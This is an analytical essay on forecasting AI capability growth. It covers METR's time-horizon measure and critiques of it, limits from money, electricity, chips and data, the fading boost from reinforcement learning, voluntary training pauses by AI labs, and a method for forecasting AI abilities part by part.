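Unlike the ECI, METR's measure has a true zero and familiar units. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. If a model solved every task, any horizon beyond the longest task would fit the results. The measure can therefore saturate too, which is why METR does not trust its estimates above 16 hours.

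METR could have chosen a threshold other than 50%. In its fitted curve, the log-odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises, so a model's horizons at 50% and 80% determine the whole curve. The table is based on METR's original task set, with figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder and both models' curves extrapolated to 99%.

| Reliability | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
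| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 looks twice as good as GPT-5, about equal to it, or a quarter as good, depending on the row. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

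The reversal in the last row is probably noise. METR gives every model its own slope, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 scoring measures. With a shared slope, a model that leads at 50% reliability also leads at every other level.

The shape of the curve matters more. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's method with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task, as if a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the two methods ranked models similarly and gave similar 50% horizons. Their 99% horizons would be far apart, since a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes under exponential decay, compared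 with 7 seconds in the table. The paper concludes that horizons summarise one benchmark and depend on its tasks and on the people who set the human times.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are too unlike real work for the chart to support claims about automation. He cites METR's own list of differences. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and few tasks make it use a scarce resource sparingly or face a severe penalty for a mistake.

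METR agrees with much of this. It advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR's own engineers were roughly ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's code. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. These faults make the horizon a bad estimate of how much of a working day AI can take over. They would distort the trend only if their effect changed over time. Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that it did, since the horizon on the company's own research grew more slowly than METR's.

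Another test of the measure is whether the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems. Their curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so some tenfold increases in the horizon are much easier than others.

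To check that the flat stretch wasn't a quirk of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on them. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave almost the same results for the strongest systems. They warn that tasks longer than a day could also have flat or steep stretches. Human time can also fail entirely as a guide. They cite METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding video, in which human time had little connection with AI success.

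Their analysis also scored each system's ability on a scale without units of time, although it used the tasks' human times to help estimate the scores. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its test set than of task length. The match also means that the example at the start of this section describes real data. Ability has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope in recent years, and the trend becomes exponential when METR converts ability into hours.

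### Scales that track something people care about

Whether progress is better described as a straight line or an exponential depends on how much ability an extra hour represents. As tests get harder, the time people need tends to multiply with each step in difficulty. A child learning multiplication and a doctoral student in mathematics might differ a thousandfold in the time they need for the same exam question, yet few people would call the student a thousand times more intelligent. On this view, the logarithm of the time tracks ability more closely, and the exponential mostly reflects how humans slow down on hard problems.

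Treating ability as proportional to the time horizon leads to odd conclusions about AI too. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. By that measure, one update added more ability than all earlier AI research put together.

Hours make more sense as a measure of economic value, because employers pay for them, but an AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful. METR has tried to measure value more directly with an "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR compares how much improvement people and an AI agent each produce on the same budget, counting wages, experiments and the cost of running the model. Agents tend to do well on small budgets but fall behind people on larger ones, as cheap ideas run out. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both produce the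 same improvement.

The first trial used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that contestants had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

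A dollar scale addresses a question that a research manager might ask, and it gives partial credit, whereas most benchmarks record only success or failure. But METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the trial covers a single task. The expenditure horizon would also lengthen if computing became cheaper or wages rose, even if the models did not improve, so its trend over time would partly reflect changes in prices.

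The value of a gain in reliability also depends on the job. Suppose a model proves a hard theorem on 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 100 tries, and a proof checker can identify it. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% would make the model far more productive, while raising it from 90% to 99% would help a mathematician very little. In bookkeeping, where each undetected error costs money, a model that is right 90% of the time may be useless, and going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten errors. Mathematicians could therefore stop caring about further gains in a test score before accountants start to.

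## What could make the growth level off

A forecaster who knows what limits a trend can estimate when it will slow. AI developers depend on money, electricity, chips, training data and new methods, and they or their governments could also choose to limit development. A shortage of money, electricity or chips would slow AI progress mainly by slowing the growth of computing power.

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Tadepalli uses an estimate that compute accounts for 54% of the growth in METR's time horizon and better algorithms account for the rest. The table shows how the time horizon's recent doubling time of 131 days would change if compute grew more slowly while algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

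| Growth in training compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 131 days |
| 2.5-fold a year | 171 days |
| 1.5-fold a year | 220 days |
| None | 285 days |

None of these rows describes a plateau, although slower research would make the lower rows worse. Capability would stop rising only if the shortage halted research altogether.

### Money

The cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. Together these give the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute. If costs kept growing at that rate for four more years, a $1 billion training run would become a $150 billion one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the cost of continued scaling in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

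Developers are already spending more than they earn. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That implies OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, when its revenue was about $13 billion. Investors cover the difference because revenue is also growing quickly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that major model providers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year.

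Even the very large companies that build most of the data centres cannot keep increasing their spending faster than their revenue indefinitely. Capital spending by the biggest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of the combined revenue of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The IEA expected this spending to rise by another 75% in 2026. If spending kept rising at that rate while revenue grew by 15% a year, it would exceed the five companies' entire revenue in 2029. The IEA also says data centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building now depends on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn.

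Those expectations worsened in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. An AI infrastructure fund was down more than 43% for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

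Funding was still available, however. Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Share prices also affect computing power only after a delay, because companies have already paid for many of the chips and buildings that will come into use over the next year or two.

A crash would probably delay growth in AI developers' compute by months rather than stop it. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that if the bubble burst, the models of 2031 might have a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. That is a delay of about eight months if compute is growing fivefold a year, or about 14 months if it is growing 2.5-fold.

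A lasting cap on budgets would matter more. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.5-fold a year, which is four times slower than now on a logarithmic scale. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the same forum, similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Based on the table above, the time horizon would then double about every 220 days, close to the seven months that METR first measured.

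Better algorithms can partly make up for a fixed budget. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. Some of that fall reflects price competition, but at that rate a developer with a flat budget could still run far more AI each year.

### Electricity and chips

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase. The agency's earlier 2026 report projected that consumption at AI-focused data centres would triple over those five years. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% recorded in 2025.

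The IEA badly underestimated solar power for years, so its forecasts of fast-growing technologies deserve some suspicion. It has done better on data centres, whose electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. It also gives specific reasons for expecting slower growth. The slides in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) list bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

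Buildings are a smaller obstacle than the grid. Epoch AI finds that a developer can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, new renewable plants take one to five years, and transmission work can take three to five times longer. Long lead times also make expansion riskier. A company that wants its compute to grow fivefold every year commits to five times its present compute if it must order one year ahead. If it must order three years ahead, it commits to 125 times its present compute before it knows whether the next two generations of models will be profitable.

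Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* illustrated this argument with Meta's Hyperion site, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. If lead times do slow growth, developers have so far found ways to reduce their effect.

A few training runs could keep growing even if the total electricity supply grew slowly. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The IEA expects the world to add about 120 gigawatts of data centre capacity by then, three quarters of it for AI, so one run would use 4% to 18% of the new AI capacity. Several companies could each train a model at that scale, but only by leaving less capacity for customers and research.

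The largest training runs are also taking up a growing share of the world's chips. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power used by the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, so their share of the world's chips doubles every year. If the largest run uses 1% of the chips today, at this rate the largest run would need all of them in less than seven years. A developer that owns a tenth of the world's chips would need all of its own for such a run in a little over three years.

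Developers have also gained compute by letting each run last longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of past growth. That has a limit too. A run that must finish on a given date can last longer only by starting earlier, with worse chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at rate g, a run of length L accomplishes an amount proportional to:

L · exp(−gL)

This is greatest when L equals 1/g. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is 1.5 and the best run length is eight months. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach their maximum useful length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about threefold.

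Epoch AI's projections nevertheless point to several more years of growth. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. Chip supply alone would have allowed 9 × 10²⁹, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. At fivefold growth a year, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in spring 2029. In November 2026 Epoch AI still wrote that the trends appeared set to continue through 2030, which requires either a higher limit than it estimated in 2024 or slower growth before 2030.

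Slower growth in chips may not show up as slower growth in capability. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since, yet the ECI and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024. Capacity for running models may now become the tighter constraint. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's data, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Much of that growth came from one unusually good generation of Nvidia chips, each of which can serve eight times as many agents as an older H200. The next generation should bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold.

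Shortages of electricity and chips are good reasons to expect slower growth between 2027 and 2030, but developers can partly work around both. They can train one model across several sites, generate power from gas on site while they wait for a grid connection, or use designs that need less memory.

### Data

Text is the input with the clearest limit, because people have written a finite amount of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030.

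Chinchilla, the DeepMind model, used 20 training tokens for each parameter, close to the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of training compute:

D = √(C/0.3)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 41 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would need about 820 trillion, but today's indexed web has perhaps 650 trillion tokens of text, and much of it is of poor quality. Mixture-of-experts models could run short of text sooner, since DeepSeek-V3 used 400 tokens for each active parameter. According to the forum comment on scaling laws, there may already be somewhat too little text for the compute of 2026, and there will be far too little for that of 2028 to 2030.

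Developers can stretch the supply of training data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as using new text. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the available data. Models can also write training text, but this works only if developers have some way to separate good text from bad. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when each generation learns from the unfiltered output of the one before.

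Reinforcement learning on checkable problems supplies such a filter. The new information comes from checking the text the model produces. Developers then need problems with checkable answers more than human writing. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on this kind of experience, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage of text relatively smoothly.

Training a model on its own graded attempts can substitute for other training data, but it takes a lot of compute. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to 50,000 tokens. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. Using compute in place of data makes developers more exposed to shortages of chips and electricity.

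A shortage of data, unlike a shortage of money, could make some abilities level off while others keep improving. Mathematics and programming have an almost endless supply of checkable problems. Such problems are scarcer in diplomacy, management and much scientific judgement, because results may take years to appear and nobody can rerun events to see whether another choice would have worked better. Progress in those areas would depend on how much skill carries over from checkable work.

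OpenAI's pretraining shows little sign yet of a data shortage, as log-perplexity has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. But that score measures how well the models predict code, which is one of the easier kinds of text to generate and check. Eventually, a method that learns more from each example could remove the data limit. People learn to speak, read and reason from fewer than a billion words, while a leading model uses tens of thousands of times as many.

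### Reinforcement learning as a one-off boost

Some forecasters expected the boost from reinforcement learning to be temporary because new methods have limits too. Time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with 3.3-fold a year before that. After two years, the faster pace had made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Developers achieved this without increasing their total spending on compute any faster.

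If reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute, a developer can expand it tenfold and still leave 90% for pretraining. If it already takes 20%, the same expansion would need twice the entire compute budget. In the example below, total training compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning's share stops rising at 50%.

| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
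|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50-fold |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25-fold |
| 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5-fold |
| 4 | 62,500 | 50% | 31,250 | 5-fold |

If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds one unit of ability, reinforcement learning adds 1.7 units in the first year, 1.4 in the second and 0.7 in each later year. That is a fall of almost 60% from the peak, assuming total compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The slowdown would be much sharper if budgets also stopped growing. Compute would then rise only 1.5-fold a year, and the yearly contribution would fall to about a tenth of its peak.

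The forecast was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. The 2026 slowdown has not happened. In Epoch AI's November figures, the best ECI score was still rising by 14 points a year, the same pace since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. METR found that progress had instead sped up at Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. After METR published this, several forecasters moved their dates for very advanced AI earlier, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

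The forecasters may still have been right about reinforcement learning. Its contribution could have started to fade in 2026 while better pretraining and AI-assisted research made up the difference. Outsiders cannot check, because developers do not publish how they divide their training compute. Still, the failed forecast shows that it is risky to predict when progress will slow based on when one method will run out. The arithmetic limits how fast reinforcement learning can grow, but it does not limit what else researchers might find. Reinforcement learning itself arrived while gains from larger base models were becoming more expensive.

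### Deliberate restraint

Developers could also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

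The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the six-week delay to have little effect. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the postponed run can start with better methods. Even a complete six-week halt would be hard to see on METR's chart. With a 131-day doubling time, it would leave the horizon about 20% shorter than otherwise, well within the measurement error.

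Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The group estimates that following this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require of all leading developers, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These rules have more effect than postponing a single run because they slow every round of the feedback between better models and faster research.

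Outsiders have little way to verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has paused. It stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that GPT-6 Astra was very good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). But each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and staff, a problem described in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Voluntary pauses by a single company are therefore likely to stay short.

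Governments acting together could hold AI capability near a chosen level, which none of the shortages is likely to do. People disagree about whether they should. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think making AI safe will take many years, so they want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

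How long such a limit worked would depend on its design. If governments capped only the size of training runs, researchers could keep finding more efficient methods. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a developer could, after about two years, stay within the cap and match results that had previously required a run ten times as large. The AI Futures Project favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow the search for those methods as well.

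## How to forecast a mixed category of technologies

A shortage of chips would slow many kinds of AI at once, while a shortage of good training examples would slow only some. A forecaster who tracks only a combined total for AI can't tell these shortages apart, because a sum of S-curves can keep rising while one curve flattens, or pause just before another takes off.

### Three curves and their total

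Suppose three abilities, A, B and C, are each scored from 0 to 100. Each follows a logistic curve with a rate r of 1 per year, and their midpoints fall in 2024, 2028 and 2034.

| Year | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2024 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 52 |
| 2026 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 100 |
| 2028 | 98 | 50 | 0 | 148 |
| 2030 | 100 | 88 | 2 | 190 |
| 2032 | 100 | 98 | 12 | 210 |
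| 2034 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 2036 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 288 |
| 2038 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 298 |

From 2022 to 2030, the total gains between 40 and 48 points every two years. This looks like one steady trend, even though A has nearly stopped improving by 2028 and C has barely started. The total then gains only 20 points between 2030 and 2032. In 2032, an analyst could fit a single logistic curve with a ceiling of 220, which passes within 4 points of every total since 2024, and conclude that the category had almost finished improving. But the total is 298 in 2038. If the analyst had looked at C separately, they would have seen it rise from 2 to 12 in two years, a sign that their conclusion might be wrong.

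Growth in the total peaks around 2024, 2028 and 2034, each time because one ability is at its midpoint, so no single bend describes the total. In 2028, only ability B is halfway to its ceiling, although the average score of 49 suggests that the whole category is.

### How far tasks differ

Real AI systems are just as uneven. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, includes two more success rates.

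| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Broader groupings hide some of this spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

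Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But averages like these can rise without any gain in ability if the mix of tasks changes. For example, if monitoring grew from a fifth of all tasks to half, and the rest were writing serving code, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even if agents got no better at either.

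OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026) reports. The company's September data make this plausible, because the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, where they succeed most often, had grown notably since January. But researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would lower the average.

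According to the September report, OpenAI at the time used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If success is harder to judge on messy tasks, and agents also fail more of them, leaving those tasks out makes the published success rates too high. In over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that counted as successes, a person had stepped in at least once.

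METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress across nine benchmarks and Tesla's driver-assistance software. For the many benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed that the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time a task doubles in length, the average in its own tests. It then estimated the time horizon that would produce the published score.

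| Domain | 50% time horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths and programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind programming. At Tesla's pace, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. According to Epoch AI, the best systems at the time solved little more than 40% of a set of computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, yet succeeded at some programming tasks that took people an hour.

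The cause of a gap matters as much as its size. The researchers who built one of the computer-use tests traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools could remove that limit quickly without improving a model's reasoning. METR cautioned that inaccurate clicks might not explain the poor results on its other computer-use benchmark.

Time horizon doesn't work as a measure of ability on video, because a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend would give it a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. A forecaster who measured every ability by time horizon would have concluded that this model was far better at answering questions about videos than any system was at programming.

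METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It also warned that people may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slow domains. None of the tests covered the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

The November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues partly filled that gap with tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a kind of task that METR (2026) had used when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below". That improvement would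 not appear in a count of useful designs, though two ratings a year apart are too few to show a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton found a similar weakness in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and they finished with more than half of their budget for running models unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that bias can't explain the unspent budget.

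### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

Naam argues that even within AI research, benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. For the same models, horizons at 80% reliability were 33 times longer when he derived them from benchmarks than in OpenAI's own records, and 41 times longer than in Google's. (The 133-fold gap mentioned earlier compares OpenAI's records with the projected best model on 1 September.)

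He blames the way tasks are selected. Evaluators need tasks that a computer can score, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. METR (2026) adds that developers can train a model on anything a computer can grade, so an evaluator who wants computer-scored tasks to match real work has to make them more realistic than the developers' own.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates supports Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes for the company's agents. In this calculation, the two groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and METR's logistic curve is drawn through the two success rates.

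| Reliability | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The bottom row fits Naam's claim that the horizon has grown slowly, but in the top row it doubled about every five months, close to METR's 131 days. So his evidence for slow growth depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. Both rows are based on only two success rates per month, and the 80% figures require extending the curve to much shorter tasks.

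Naam discusses three objections to his comparison. One is that he converted Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons, a use the index may not suit. The conversion affects the size of the gap but probably didn't create it. In February 2026, METR directly estimated an 80% time horizon of about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, five times the figure Naam found inside OpenAI months later.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This cannot affect the 33-fold ratio, which compares each model with itself, but it could explain a little of the 133-fold ratio, since a six-month lead would lengthen a horizon about 2.6-fold at METR's pace. Anthropic has published less about its agents' work, and it redacted much of what METR saw. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with a person supervising, and Infobae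 notes that no measured task ran entirely without people. Neither finding suggests a lead large enough to matter here.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. In real work, no agent can complete some requests, perhaps because it lacks access to a file or because the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, that would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length but shorten the 50% horizon by only a third. If 19% were impossible, those tasks would account for the entire 33-fold gap.

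However, a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month, so it could not explain why the gap grew between June and October. An employer who wants to know how much work agents can take over should also count the impossible tasks, because people still have to deal with them. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as hours of work that a company can hand over. It is much weaker evidence about the models' underlying ability or about whether progress is slowing.

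### A forecasting procedure

These differences suggest forecasting the parts separately and then putting them back together.

1. Define the outcome, including the measure and the date. Nobody can score the forecast "AI will level off by 2028". Richard Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to trends in capability. Those are different outcomes and need separate forecasts.

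2. Split the category where the mechanism or the limit differs. A useful test is whether something that stopped one part would also stop the other. Inaccurate clicking holds back computer use but not mathematics, so the two need separate curves. Two kinds of programming task that improve through the same training can share one.

3. Fit several curve shapes to each part. These should include no change, steady growth and an S-curve with a range of plausible ceilings. For a percentage, use the log-odds, so that no forecast passes 100%.

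4. Hold back the latest results, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves, and give more weight to shapes that predicted them well. One simple rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the mean squared error on the held-back data. With only a few results, equal weights may do as well. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding that simple averages often beat carefully weighted ones.

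5. Allow for technologies that nobody has invented yet. If a new method has changed the pace once in seven years, and such methods arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − exp(−2/7), or 25%. (Lindy's Law gave 22% for a change in the trend.) One event is thin evidence for a rate. It is also easy to count an invention twice, because a curve fitted across the arrival of reasoning models already includes their effect.

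6. Recombine the parts in the way the outcome requires. If each completed task has value by itself, take a weighted average. If a project needs every step to succeed, multiply the chances or look for the slowest part. METR notes that the date when AI can automate all of AI research depends on the last skills it acquires.

### A small example

Suppose a research group wants to know what share of its tasks agents will complete unaided in a year. Today's success rates come from OpenAI, and every other number is invented.

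| Work | Share of tasks | Success today | If gains continue | If gains fade | Weights | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 40% | 79% | 93% | 85% | 20% and 80% | 87% |
| Launching runs | 30% | 35% | 65% | 45% | 50% and 50% | 55% |
| Writing serving code | 30% | 25% | 45% | 30% | 80% and 20% | 42% |

The weights come from held-back results. For monitoring, the curve with continuing gains typically missed by 6 points and the curve with fading gains by 3. Weighting each curve by the inverse square of its error gives the one with fading gains four times as much weight. For launching runs, both curves missed by the same amount. For serving code, the curve with continuing gains did twice as well.

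Weighting the last column by each kind of work's share gives an overall forecast of 64%, up from 50% today. The group then allows a 20% chance that a new method arrives in time and raises the rates for launching to 80% and for serving code to 70%. The overall rate would then be 80%, so the forecast averaged over both cases rises to 67%.

If a project needs one task of each kind, and the tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance that agents finish it unaided is the product of the three rates. That chance almost triples, from 7% today to 20% in the forecast, before allowing for inventions. The average of the three rates rises by about a quarter.

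Forecasters also need to consider whether the parts could fade together. If the parts are independent, the chance that all three fade is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. A shared cause, such as a chip shortage, could raise that chance to 20% without changing any of the weights or the central forecast of 64%.

### Reasons not to split

The most obvious drawback of splitting a category is that each part has less data. If 40 results are split into eight groups of five, each covering the same period as the full set, the error in each group's growth rate is about 2.8 times as large. In its comparison of domains, METR was especially unsure about desktop software because it had only one benchmark of that kind, without enough detail to measure how success fell with task length.

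A compromise is to estimate each part from both its own results and those of the whole category. The weight on the part's own trend is:

w = v / (v + s²)

Here v is the variance of the true growth rates across parts, and s is the standard error of this part's measured rate. Suppose one ability seems to double twice a year, with a standard error of 1, while the category averages three doublings a year and its parts typically differ from that average by 0.5. The weight on the ability's own rate is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the best estimate is 2.8 doublings a year. As results accumulate, s shrinks and the part's own trend gets more weight.

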